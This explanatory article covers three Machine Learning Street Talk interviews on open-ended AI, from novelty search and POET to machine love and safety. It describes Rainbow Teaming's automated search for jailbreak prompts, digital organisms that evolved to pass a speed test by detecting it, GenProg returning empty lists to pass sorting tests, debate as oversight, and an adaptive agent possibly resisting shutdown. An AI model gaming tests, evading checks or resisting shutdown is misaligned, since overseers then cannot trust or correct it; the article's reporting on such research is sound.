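# Open-ended AI and safety on Machine Learning Street Talk: the interviews with Joel Lehman, Tim Rocktäschel and Jeff Clune

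## The podcast, the three interviews and the idea of open-endedness

Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) is a podcast about artificial intelligence. Tim Scarfe runs it, Keith Duggar appears regularly, and by November 2026 it had reached 274 episodes. Most are conversations of about an hour with a single researcher, and the subjects extend beyond machine learning to neuroscience and the philosophy of mind. AI safety comes up often. Its listed guests for 2025 and 2026 include Connor Leahy, who warns that uncontrolled AI could subordinate humanity, and three researchers from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for hidden goals.

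Between March 2023 and January 2025, Machine Learning Street Talk interviewed three researchers who work on open-endedness, the property of a process that keeps producing new and interesting things without a fixed end goal. Joel Lehman's episode, *Machine Love* (16 March 2023), runs for 2 hours 10 minutes. It takes its title from a paper in which Lehman draws on psychology, especially Erich Fromm's, to ask how an AI system might treat its users with care and respect. Tim Rocktäschel, of University College London and Google DeepMind, appeared in *Open-Ended AI* (4 October 2024), a 55-minute episode about whether open-endedness is the way to superhuman intelligence. In the two-hour *Agent AI Needs Darwin* (4 January 2025), Jeff Clune, a professor at the University of British Columbia, discusses algorithms that would keep inventing as evolution does.

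The chapter lists show roughly how much of the interviews was about safety. None of the 18 chapter titles in Lehman's interview contains the word "safety", though a three-minute chapter is called "Machine Hate" and a 25-minute one "Societal Harms". Rocktäschel's interview has two chapters, together under six minutes, on attacks against AI systems and on the safety of language models. Clune's has a 23-minute block on safety and governance, right after three and a half minutes on interpreting and monitoring AI systems.

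Scarfe's published notes for each episode contain a summary, the chapters and a list of references. He words the summaries himself, including the call to regulate the most advanced models that the notes attribute to Clune, so only a transcript can support a quotation from a guest. An account of the three conversations therefore has to draw on the notes, any accessible transcripts, and the guests' own papers and other interviews.

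### Two processes that have not stopped

Most machine learning programs work on one problem and stop when they solve it or get stuck. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, suggest thinking of life on Earth, by contrast, as a single run of a single algorithm that began billions of years ago with something like one simple cell and has since produced photosynthesis, flight and the human brain. Kenneth Stanley supervised Lehman's doctorate and is behind much of the work in this field. Clune is also drawn to the comparison. "Evolution has been innovating endlessly for 3.5 billion years," he told Gormely (2022), in *New Vector Faculty Member Jeff Clune's quest to create open-ended AI systems*, and he wondered whether a computer could host a similar process.

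Human culture is the other known example of open-endedness. Millions of people build on each other's ideas, and one school of painting or music leads to the next without anyone planning the sequence. Since brains and biological evolution work very differently, Stanley and colleagues think open-endedness can probably arise in other systems too, including neural networks.

An open-ended search is an algorithm meant to have this property, whether it uses evolution, gradient training (the step-by-step adjustment by which neural networks normally learn) or language models. An artifact is anything the search produces, such as a design, a program, a game level or a theory. In the abstract of an ICLR talk, *Open-Endedness, World Models, and the Automation of Innovation*, Rocktäschel describes open-ended systems as ones that generate "endless sequences of novel but learnable artifacts". He credits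 Stanley, Lehman and Clune with pioneering the idea in AI. A formal definition that he and his colleagues published in 2024 is also based on novelty and learnability.

Evolution is relevant to artificial intelligence because it produced human intelligence. In an interview that UBC (2021) reproduces, Clune said that researchers in ordinary AI work are looking for building blocks without knowing what the blocks are or how many they will need, and will then have to fit them all together. He would rather have an automated search find and combine the blocks, which is the idea behind what he calls AI-generating algorithms.

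### Novelty search

Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, copy the best ones with small random changes, and repeat. They pick the best using a score, which normally measures how close a candidate is to the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argued that such a score can steer a search away from the goal. Their example is the woven finger trap. Pulling the fingers straight apart doesn't free them. The way out is to push them together first, which looks like a step backwards, so a program that scored moves by how far apart the fingers were would reject that move. Lehman and Stanley call such problems deceptive, and they expect more deception as goals get more ambitious, because nobody can then say what the intermediate stages should look like.

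Their alternative is novelty search, which Lehman introduced in his doctoral dissertation, according to Imbue (2021), a company that interviewed him about it. It leaves the goal out of the score altogether. The researcher first decides what is to count as a behaviour. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley took the spot where the robot stands when its time runs out. The program then compares each new behaviour with those of the current population and with an archive, a stored collection of earlier behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. The novelty of a behaviour *x* is its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours among these:

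$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the *i*-th nearest neighbour. A high value means that few robots have ended up anywhere near. High scorers get to reproduce, and any behaviour above a set threshold also enters the archive, which discourages the search from going back over old ground. The program still checks whether each robot has reached the goal, but only so that it knows when to stop.

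In the experiment, a small neural network drove a simulated robot with six distance sensors and a crude compass pointing at the goal. Lehman and Stanley ran the same evolutionary algorithm with the same settings but chose parents in three ways: by how close the robot finished to the goal, by novelty, and at random. The entries below show how many runs produced a successful robot and, where the paper reports it, the average number of trials this took.

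| Maze | Nearness to goal | Novelty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 (56,334 trials) | 40 of 40 (18,274 trials) | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 (35,109 trials) | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not run |

In the hard maze, several dead ends lie close to the goal. Robots under the first scheme got stuck in them, and choosing parents by score worked no better than choosing them at random.

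Lehman and Stanley designed that maze to be misleading, so 39 against 3 is not a typical margin. They did get a similar result on a task they had not designed to mislead, a two-legged robot learning to walk, where novelty search produced robots that walked significantly further than those bred for distance. But the last row of the table shows that with two walls removed from the maze, novelty search did not beat goal-seeking by a statistically significant amount. A robot could keep earning novelty by wandering off across the empty plain at a slightly different angle each time, without learning anything about corridors. The walls partly explain novelty search's earlier success, because inside them the only new places to reach were further along the maze.

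Researchers in the field call the missing quality "interestingness". It separates worthwhile novelty from trivial novelty. Nobody has a satisfactory formula for it, and Stanley and colleagues doubt that any formula can ignore context, since a bicycle's gears are an innovation only in a world with hills and people who want to climb them. Much of the later work, particularly Clune's, uses a language model to judge what is interesting.

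### Stepping stones

Lehman and Stanley argue that ignoring a goal can help to reach it because discoveries depend on stepping stones, intermediate results that lead to a later discovery but often don't resemble it. Their walking robot begins by falling over. Scoring it by distance favours the robot that falls furthest forward, which is a poor start for learning to walk. Novelty search rewards each new way of falling, and once the robots have used up the simple ways, the next new behaviour is staying upright for a moment.

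The best-known stepping stone in the field is a picture of an alien-looking face on Picbreeder, a website from Stanley's laboratory. Visitors to the site picked the images they liked from a set of small computer-generated ones, the program generated variations on them, and the visitors repeated this until they had something worth publishing. Any other visitor could then carry on from there. Stanley found the face, which another visitor had bred, and began to breed from it, expecting more aliens. Over the following rounds the eyes moved down the picture until they looked to him like wheels. He then chose variants that strengthened the resemblance and ended up with a car. If he had come to the site wanting a car, he would have had no reason to open the picture of the alien.

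The story also shows that an archive does more than measure novelty. The alien face was still there when Stanley came along because the site had kept it for its own sake. An algorithm that discarded every image unlike a car would have lost it. Stanley and Lehman make the same argument about music in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*: jazz and blues led to rock and roll, though no one had made rock and roll an objective. Such histories are biased, since people tell them about discoveries that happened. They show that some good things arrive by unplanned routes, but not how often pursuing a goal directly would have worked just as well. Sometimes it does, as in the medium maze, which goal-seeking solved every time.

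### Inventing the problems too

People kept Picbreeder going, but novelty search alone eventually runs out of new things to find, because a maze contains only so many places and a robot has only so many sensible ways to walk. Stanley and colleagues wrote in 2017 that such methods stop producing anything interesting within days. In their account, nature avoids this because its solutions create new problems. Trees were one solution to the problem of survival, and their existence made it possible for giraffes to evolve. To keep going for long, a search would have to produce new problems as well as solutions. Jonathan Brant and Stanley had just tried this with mazes that evolved alongside the robots solving them.

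The next step was POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, which Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley published in 2019. It starts with a simulated two-legged walker on a flat course. From time to time the program copies an existing course with random changes, such as a wider gap, a taller stump or rougher ground. It discards copies that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers and gives priority to those least like earlier courses. Each course it keeps gets its own walker, which trains there. The program also repeatedly tests walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's walker when another does better.

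These exchanges let one course serve as a stepping stone to another. In one run, the walker on flat ground had settled into a shuffle with one knee on the floor. This gait worked well enough to move forward but was hard to improve by small changes. A copy of the walker went to a course with stumps, where it had to stand up to get over them. When the program moved the upright walker back to the flat course, it beat the one that shuffled. Wang and colleagues also trained new walkers directly on some of the hardest courses POET had made, and those walkers failed. POET is still limited, because it can vary only the gaps, stumps, steps and roughness of a course, so it will never produce a door or a second walker to race against.

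### The safety question

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once someone optimises it as a target. The maze robots are a small example. Distance from the goal is a fair way to judge a wandering robot, but when a search breeds thousands of robots to reduce that distance, they collect in the nearest dead end. People who work on open-endedness often cite the law as a reason to give up fixed scores. But it also applies to novelty, as the robots on the empty plain showed, and there is no reason why it should not apply to a safety score. If a search makes thousands of variants and keeps those that pass a set of safety tests, some will pass only because the tests miss what is wrong with them.

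Stanley, Lehman and Soros were more hopeful in 2017. They pointed out that human values came out of an open-ended process, so it might be easier to find the conditions under which good values evolve than to write those values down as mathematics. For example, one could build an artificial world in which gentle cooperation flourishes. But the process that produced human kindness also produced parasites, and the three had no experiment to support their idea.

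An open-ended search is worth running because it produces things that nobody anticipated, and for the same reason it is hard to check for danger in advance. An engineer testing a lift, by contrast, knows what it is for and can list the ways it might fail. Inspecting the search's current archive is of limited help, since a harmless program in it may be a stepping stone to a harmful one, just as nobody could have told from the alien face that it would lead to a car. A developer can confine the search to a space as small as a maze, where little can go wrong, but it will soon run out of new things to find. People can instead approve every step, as they did on Picbreeder, but then the search moves no faster than they do.

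## Joel Lehman, March 2023: machine love, and control against creativity

Joel Lehman made his name with novelty search and with *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, the book he wrote with Kenneth Stanley. He told Filan (2025), host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that he had also been a researcher at Uber AI and OpenAI. His conversation with Scarfe covered much more than algorithms. Machine Learning Street Talk's chapter list starts with subjectivity and Thomas Nagel's question of what it is like to be a bat. Lehman and Scarfe spend about a quarter of an hour on love as action rather than feeling. Later chapters cover self-help, meditation, "machine hate" and societal harms. Another pairs the "human reward function" with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good using evidence and calculation. "Reward function" is a term from reinforcement learning, in which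 a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

Throughout his work, Lehman is suspicious of maximising any single number. In *Machine Love*, the paper behind the episode, he applies that suspicion to the products people use every day.

### Wants and flourishing

Social media feeds and recommendation systems learn from what people click on and how long they stay. The usual justification is revealed preference, the idea from economics that people's choices show what they want. Lehman objects that on this view addiction can't exist, since the addict keeps choosing the drug. He thinks that systems built to satisfy momentary wants can work against people's flourishing, especially once companies learn to engineer super-stimuli, which trigger an instinct more strongly than anything in the environment where it evolved. His examples include cheesecake and social media. Scrolling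 through a feed may soothe a lonely person without addressing the loneliness. This is an example of Goodhart's law, in which engagement stops being a good measure once it becomes the target.

Lehman wants machines to offer machine love, which he defines as "unconditional support enabling humans to autonomously pursue their own growth and development". He draws on positive psychology, the study of what makes lives go well, and on Erich Fromm's *The Art of Loving*, which treats love as a learnable skill. For Fromm, the skill has four parts. Care is active concern for someone's life and growth, and responsibility is being able and ready to respond. Respect means wanting the other person to grow in their own way and for their own sake, and knowledge means understanding them more deeply over time.

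None of this requires machines to feel anything, and Lehman doesn't want them to pretend to. He would rather have a social network help lonely people find each other than give them an AI companion.

### Maslow's Gridworld

The psychologist Abraham Maslow ranked human needs in five levels, from food and shelter through safety, belonging and esteem to self-actualisation, or realising one's potential. Lehman built a small simulation based on this ranking. An agent wanders over a grid on which some squares meet one of the five needs. It attends to its lowest unmet need and stays on a square that meets it until that need is full or a lower one runs down. These squares vary in how strongly they attract the agent (salience) and how fast they satisfy the need (replenishment rate). In the supportive version, squares with higher salience also replenish faster. In the adversarial version, Lehman added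 belonging squares that attract strongly but replenish slowly, to represent social media.

The agent met significantly fewer of its needs in the adversarial world and spent more time engaged. Lehman then let an optimiser redesign the belonging squares, starting from the supportive world. When the optimiser maximised engagement, flourishing also rose at first, then fell as the grid filled with attractive squares that satisfied very little. A company looking only at the early figures would have seen no conflict between the two. But the agent follows fixed rules and can't learn to avoid a bad square, so the outcome follows almost directly from the set-up, as Lehman acknowledges. The simulation shows how engagement can rise while flourishing falls, but not how often this happens in real life.

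There is no flourishing score outside a simulation, so Lehman tried to estimate flourishing with a language model, OpenAI's davinci-003. He gave it plain logs of the agent's day, with entries such as 280 minutes of social media between work and a meal, and prompted it to judge as a thoughtful friend whether this person was growing. The answer was consistently no for the adversarial world and yes for the supportive one.

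But some people thrive on social media, so Lehman created two kinds of simulated user whose outward behavior is identical. One kind is hooked, and the other has found a supportive community of creative people. The log-reading system wrongly classed the thriving users as not flourishing. A version that first asked users how they felt about what they were doing reliably told the two kinds apart. However, it also said it was sorry or glad to hear things, a show of feeling that Lehman wanted to avoid.

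To test Fromm's "knowledge", Lehman had the model write diaries of simulated romances and then infer each partner's attachment style, or how they handle closeness. The model made no mistakes about couples in which both partners were secure, or in which one was anxious and the other avoidant, when it had at least four entries and answered only if it was 95% confident. It usually missed the insecurity when an insecure person was dating a secure one.

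A language model generated both the users' words and the evaluations of them, and no human subjects took part. Lehman names human studies as the next step. They might well be harder, because his simulated users accurately report how they are doing when asked. Elsewhere in the paper, he stresses that real people often don't understand themselves.

### Who decides what counts as growth

A system that promotes growth needs some idea of what growth is, and its designers could impose theirs. Lehman uses Maslow and Fromm as examples and doesn't claim that either is right. He distinguishes support from paternalism by whether the user can overrule the system. He thinks users' reports of their own experience should count for more than the system's general assumptions, and that users should be able to opt out or, ideally, swap in a different model. He wants many versions of machine love for different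 cultures, each tried on a small scale first. A single system could also hold several conceptions of love at once, act where they agree, and avoid anything deeply harmful under any one of them.

He also hopes that a rich set of principles will be harder to over-optimise than a single measure. The experiments don't test this, because in the one case where he optimised the gridworld for care, the target was a single number, the probability the language model assigned to "yes". Flourishing did rise, but in a toy world an optimiser has few ways to raise that probability without helping the agent.

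The right to overrule a system is less useful when the system changes what its user wants. Lehman encountered this problem when he used data from Goodreads, a book review site, hoping to recommend books that might change a reader's life. When he ranked books by the share of reviewers who reported such a change, self-help titles came out on top, and he suspected that some had only given readers a burst of excitement. He told Filan that a recommender might describe how a book could affect readers before they choose it, or let them name an aspiration, such as being able to enjoy *Ulysses* one day. Both ideas leave the decision with the reader's present self. But Lehman pointed out that his childhood self, who wanted to be an astronaut, might find his present life boring, and it isn't obvious which self should judge.

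In 2024 he and Amanda Ngo argued in an essay in The Gradient, *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, that nobody has to settle the definition of wellbeing first. People broadly agree on many of its ingredients, such as close relationships and meaningful work, and communities could write their own principles for the models they use. The question would then be who writes a community's principles. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda whose contributors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that a system may hold users to their own higher goals only if they consent, and that nobody else should set those goals for them. This is close to Lehman's position and has the same difficulty when the system has helped to shape a user's goals.

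### Control against creativity

The designer of a recommendation system at least knows what kind of product they are building, but in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) consider searches that invent things nobody specified. They distinguish the ideal objective (what the developer really wants, including that nobody gets hurt) from the explicit incentives (what the search rewards) and the agent incentives (what the resulting agents pursue for themselves).

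In ordinary machine learning, the reward closely matches what the developer wants, as when a developer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the reward is a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something good. Biological evolution, for instance, rewarded only survival and reproduction, and human intelligence was one of the results. The agents' own drives can then diverge from the reward. Hunger kept our ancestors alive, but in rich countries more people now die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation.

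Even a direct reward can fail to capture what the designer intended. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) documents this in a collection of 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one, GenProg, a system that repairs software by evolving its code, had to fix a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted.

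Charles Ofria's experiment is more worrying for anyone who relies on safety tests. He was studying digital organisms that copy themselves, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test always supplied the same inputs, and the surviving organisms stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs. Ofria made the test inputs as random as those in the normal environment. Organisms then evolved to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. Finally, he tracked copying speeds along each family line in the normal environment and removed any organism that copied faster than its ancestors.

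Researchers sent in these stories because they were striking, so the collection can't show how often such things happen. Ofria's case does show that organisms with no intention to deceive can evolve to pass a test without having the property the researcher wanted, simply because he deletes those that fail. Ofria found out because he could measure his organisms' speed outside the test, which a developer may be unable to do with a property such as harmlessness.

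Most AI safety researchers would want to close the gaps between what developers want, what they reward and what their agents do. Ecoffet and his co-authors hesitate, because they think nearly everything of moral worth in human life came from people breaking away from evolution's incentive to reproduce. Justice, art and friendship would count as waste if offspring were the only goal. An open-ended search might similarly do best if its agents break away from what it rewards. However, humans are judging their own outcome when they approve of it. A developer whose agents broke away from their incentives would be in evolution's position, and could not be sure of liking the agents' new values.

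Ecoffet and colleagues explain why control may reduce creativity by imagining two societies working towards the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, and somebody may publish a better way to make a biological weapon. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell each other, and progress suffers badly. The comparison is a metaphor, but they also mention real cases, which had mixed results. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and others bred tame foxes in only 30 generations. But the cane toads that people released in Australia did great ecological damage and didn't solve the problem they were meant to solve. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that guidance that suits a system early on may stop working as the system changes.

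The 2020 paper makes few confident recommendations and proposes many experiments. One is to stop a search partway, continue it as several runs with different random seeds, and see how far the results diverge, which would show how predictable such a search is. Another is a benchmark in which novelty search must find as many new robot behaviours as possible without the robot ever hitting a wall. This is difficult because a search normally learns that something is bad by trying it. The three researchers also want automatic tools for understanding neural networks, since a search may invent designs that would take people far too long to analyse by hand.

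### Coping with the unforeseen

Tight control also depends on knowing what to prepare for. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that the field neglects what the economist Frank Knight in 1921 called uncertainty, meaning surprises to which nobody can assign a probability. Developers usually "anticipate-and-train", which means they train one model on every situation they can think of and hope that it copes with the rest. Evolution works by "diversify-and-filter". It keeps producing different ways of living, and later conditions eliminate those that fail. When zebra mussels reached the American Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s, they thrived even though nothing had specifically prepared them for those waters.

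Part of the trouble lies in the standard objective of reinforcement learning, the discounted sum of future rewards:

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R_{t+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows step *t*, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a catastrophe a thousand steps away counts for about 0.004% of its full weight, so the agent has almost no reason to avoid it. Evolution has no such cut-off. Trilobites flourished for over 200 million years and still died out when better-adapted predators appeared.

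For AI safety, Lehman and his co-authors recommend building systems that can recognise an unfamiliar situation and adapt to it, instead of trying to anticipate every change. They also favour diversity, because thousands of copies of one driving program may all fail in the same rare weather. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) adopts the argument and proposes ordinary optimisation for well-defined problems and open-ended search for unforeseen ones.

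Some of the evidence Lehman and his colleagues cite was already weakening when they wrote. They give the ARC puzzles, which test whether a model can pick up unfamiliar tasks, as an example of what is hard for language models, but add that models had failed at the puzzles until recently. They also concede that open-ended systems have so far shown only limited gains in handling new situations, mostly with one or a few agents in simple worlds.

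Evolution produces robustness by letting failures die, but a developer can't release a thousand varieties of medical AI and wait to see which ones harm patients. A robust product can also be unwelcome. The zebra mussels displaced native species and clogged water pipes, and an AI agent that adapts to whatever it meets may adapt to attempts to shut it down.

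## Tim Rocktäschel, October 2024: why superhuman AI would need open-endedness

When Tim Rocktäschel talked to Scarfe in October 2024, he was a professor at University College London and head of Google DeepMind's open-endedness team, according to TWIML AI's profile *Tim Rocktäschel*. Much of *Open-Ended AI* follows a position paper he and seven DeepMind colleagues published earlier that year. The chapters on defining open-endedness, on interestingness and on the limits of existing systems cover the same topics as the paper, in much the same order.

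Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that artificial superhuman intelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms all humans across a wide range of tasks, would have to be open-ended. They start from surprise, as Lehman did when he borrowed Frank Knight's idea of uncertainty. Lehman was thinking of unexpected events that a system encounters in the world, whereas Hughes and colleagues are thinking of a system that surprises whoever is watching it.

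### Novel and learnable

An observer watches a system produce artifacts one after another. Having seen the first *t* of them, the observer predicts a later artifact *T*, and the loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how far off the prediction is. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over any randomness in the artifacts. The system is novel if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

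In words, whichever future artifact the observer picks, a less predictable one comes after it. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t'\in(t,T):\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

so that seeing more of the sequence always makes a given later artifact easier to predict. An open-ended system meets both conditions.

A system would be open-ended if each artifact contained all the ideas in the earlier ones plus one new idea, and the loss counted the ideas the observer hadn't met yet. An observer who has seen 10 artifacts has a loss of 1 on the 11th, 10 on the 20th and 20 on the 30th, so later artifacts are always harder. Once the observer has seen 15, their loss on the 20th drops from 10 to 5.

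Random noise is not open-ended. If the system rolls a fair die, the observer soon learns that each face comes up one time in six, and from then on the millionth roll is as hard to predict as the next one. Hughes and colleagues also consider a noisy television that repeatedly switches to a new, arbitrary kind of noise. It keeps surprising the viewer, but it isn't learnable, because having seen the earlier kinds of noise doesn't help the viewer predict the next.

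A finite library fails for a different reason. Someone reading a frozen copy of Wikipedia from the easiest article to the hardest will find it novel and learnable for a long time, but nothing harder follows the last article. Human readers may run into trouble sooner, because they forget what they have read. For example, a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule.

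Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. A mouse can't learn from a series of aircraft designs, an engineering student can, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace may find nothing new in them. The choice of loss function also determines what counts as interesting, because it sets which features of an artifact the observer tries to predict. This makes the definition usable in experiments, but it doesn't solve the old problem of deciding what is interesting, since someone still has to do that when choosing the loss function. The formulas also don't set a minimum for how much the observer's loss must rise. If the losses on successive artifacts run 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, they rise forever without reaching 1/2, so a system could pass the test while producing less and less that is new.

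### From the definition to superhuman AI

Rocktäschel argues that human societies accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so an ASI, which would outperform people across a wide range of tasks, would have to be able to invent in this way too.

Existing open-ended systems are too narrow. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, kept finding strategies that experts found surprising and could learn from, but only in Go. AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants, stopped producing much novelty after about a month.

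Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, have the opposite problem. They cover almost every subject, but they learned from a fixed dataset, so an observer who can model that data would eventually find nothing new in them. Hughes and colleagues doubt that a bigger dataset would fix this, because people seldom fully record how ideas and inventions develop. They think a model has to gain that experience itself, by forming hypotheses and testing them against evidence as scientists do. Open-ended search would drive this process, and the foundation model would contribute general knowledge and a sense of what people find interesting.

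"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" sketches four overlapping ways to build open-ended AI. Reinforcement learning agents could set their own goals. Models could criticise and improve their own output. A system could generate an endless supply of tasks, perhaps in simulated worlds. An evolutionary algorithm could use a language model to propose and select variations.

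The weakest step in the argument is from fixed training data to a lack of novelty. People have new ideas even though their schooling is finite too. Hughes and colleagues partly concede this, since a model's output also depends on the text it is given, and in principle it could keep recombining concepts if something outside it checked the results. They still expected progress from passive data alone to level off soon. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) judged frontier AI good enough at mathematics, programming and research to make self-improving AI plausible. This doesn't settle who was right about passive data, because developers now combine it with reinforcement learning and tool use, much as Hughes and colleagues proposed in 2024.

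An ASI might make discoveries that no human could follow. It would be superhuman, but human observers would not find it open-ended because they could not learn from what it discovered. Hughes and colleagues accept that an ASI might still find itself open-ended after people could no longer follow it, but they give human observers priority for the sake of safety. Their argument therefore makes learnability for humans a requirement for an ASI worth building, but not for ASI in general.

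### Rainbow Teaming

Open-ended systems can also leave large areas unexplored. Researchers have beaten superhuman Go programs with strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. The podcast then discusses a method Rocktäschel helped develop for finding similar weaknesses in language models.

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) automates this with MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015. MAP-Elites keeps a grid and stores the best solution found so far in each cell. In *Rainbow Teaming*, the solutions are prompts that make a model misbehave. The grid has ten categories of risk, such as violence or criminal planning, along one side and ten styles of attack along the other.

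The search picks a prompt from the archive and an empty or weak cell. One language model rewrites the prompt to suit that cell, and the program discards the result if it is too close to the original. The target model answers the new prompt. Another language model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell, and the cell keeps whichever prompt drew the more unsafe answer. Because new prompts are rewritten from old ones, an attack in one category can be a stepping stone to an attack in another. When Samvelyan and colleagues made the program start each prompt from scratch, it found fewer that worked.

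After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 prompts in the archive succeeded against two of Meta's Llama models, and 98% against two less guarded models. On average, prompts worked about half as well on models other than the one they had evolved against.

Samvelyan and colleagues then used 12 archives to train the smallest Llama 2 chat model to refuse such requests, and tested it on prompts from three archives they had held back. The success rate of these prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. The model's scores in mathematics and general knowledge dropped by less than one percentage point. But when they ran a new search against the retrained model, 39% of the resulting prompts succeeded.

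The 39% is the better guide to how safe the model had become, because an attacker would look for new attacks. The held-back prompts came from searches against the old model, so they tested whether the retrained model had learned to resist attacks like those it had trained on. Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds of searching and retraining to lower the 39%, though they didn't run them. The search also covers only the hundred cells of a grid that people laid out beforehand, so it doesn't look for kinds of harm they left out.

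### Debate, and whether people will still understand

Rainbow Teaming needs a judge that can recognise a bad answer, which gets harder as the systems being tested come to know more than their judges. Rocktäschel also co-wrote *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which tests one remedy that Geoffrey Irving and others proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a less knowledgeable judge decides between them.

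The questions were about science-fiction stories of several thousand words. The debaters could read the story, but the judges could not. One debater was assigned the right answer and the other a wrong one, and they argued for three rounds. They could quote from the story, and a tool marked genuine quotations. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. The entries below show how often the judges chose correctly.

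| Judge | Question only | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the AI systems more persuasive by generating several arguments and picking the one most likely to convince a judge. In debates, this raised the language-model judges' accuracy because it helped the debater arguing for the true answer more than its opponent, but with a single adviser it lowered accuracy.

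The debaters had an advantage over the judges because they had the text, not because they were cleverer, and many disputes have no evidence like a verified quotation. Later results are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which covers ten scientific and technological discoveries, debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%. When weaker language models were the judges, debate sometimes helped and sometimes did harm. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games, including debate and a search for sabotage in code. For a given gap in skill, overseers did best at debate, but in all four games they succeeded less often as the system they were checking grew stronger.

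Nearly six minutes of the episode are about intelligibility and the interface between humans and AI. The references for that part include David Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, a book on scientific explanation that the 2024 paper also draws on. Rocktäschel and his co-authors argue that a system stays open-ended only while its observers can learn from it. They expect people to be interested in superhuman intelligence only to the extent that they can learn to understand it.

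### Five risks, and a reply

Hughes and colleagues think that developers should work on safety and open-endedness together, and that solving five problems is the minimum for any system worth building.

The first risks they discuss come from what the AI itself makes and does. A new discovery may have harmful uses, and the danger is greater if the system can act on it immediately. Open-ended search is an aggressive form of exploration, so they suggest borrowing methods that keep reinforcement learning agents from trying dangerous actions or causing large side effects.

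People may also stop understanding the artifacts, and then they can't oversee the system. AI tools that explain other AI systems might help, as might systems designed to teach their users. Even people who understand the artifacts may be unable to steer the search, since it often has no clear goal to adjust. Without direction, it might produce obscure theorems or useless proteins. Hughes and colleagues want systems that take direction and also alert people to unexpected, important results, but they say nobody yet knows how to direct such a search without ending its open-endedness.

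The fourth problem is society's ability to adapt. Hughes and colleagues mention feedback loops like those in stock-market flash crashes, and want governments to be ready to change rules quickly without letting bad technologies become entrenched. Finally, parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Two open-ended systems could even interact and bring both to a halt. Because nobody can foresee every failure, Hughes and colleagues hope for safety measures that grow stronger with each one, which is reasonable when failures are small enough to learn from.

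Understanding is central to all this, and it doesn't amount to safety. Instructions for a new pathogen could be both novel and perfectly learnable. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, adopt the same definition of open-endedness and add a measure of harm. Let $R_t(A)$ be the harm that an observer who has seen *t* artifacts expects from artifact *A*, and let $\epsilon$ be the most they will accept. A safety certificate fails when

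$$R_t(A_{t'})\le\epsilon\quad\text{but}\quad R_t(A_{t^*})>\epsilon,\qquad t<t'<t^*$$

that is, when one artifact passes and a later one from the same system does not. A single test before release is therefore not enough.

Their seven risks overlap with the five above, but they add the difficulty of tracing how a result came about. Small early differences grow, so an investigator may be unable to rerun the search and find out what went wrong. They also add the resources a search can require. FunSearch, a DeepMind system that evolves programs, needed about a million iterations to find a useful new method for packing items into bins. Finally, they argue that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must worsen the third. Their evidence is OpenClaw, an AI agent that gained over 300,000 users within 60 days while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its registry of add-on skills. OpenClaw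 grew faster than its security improved, which is common in software and doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable.

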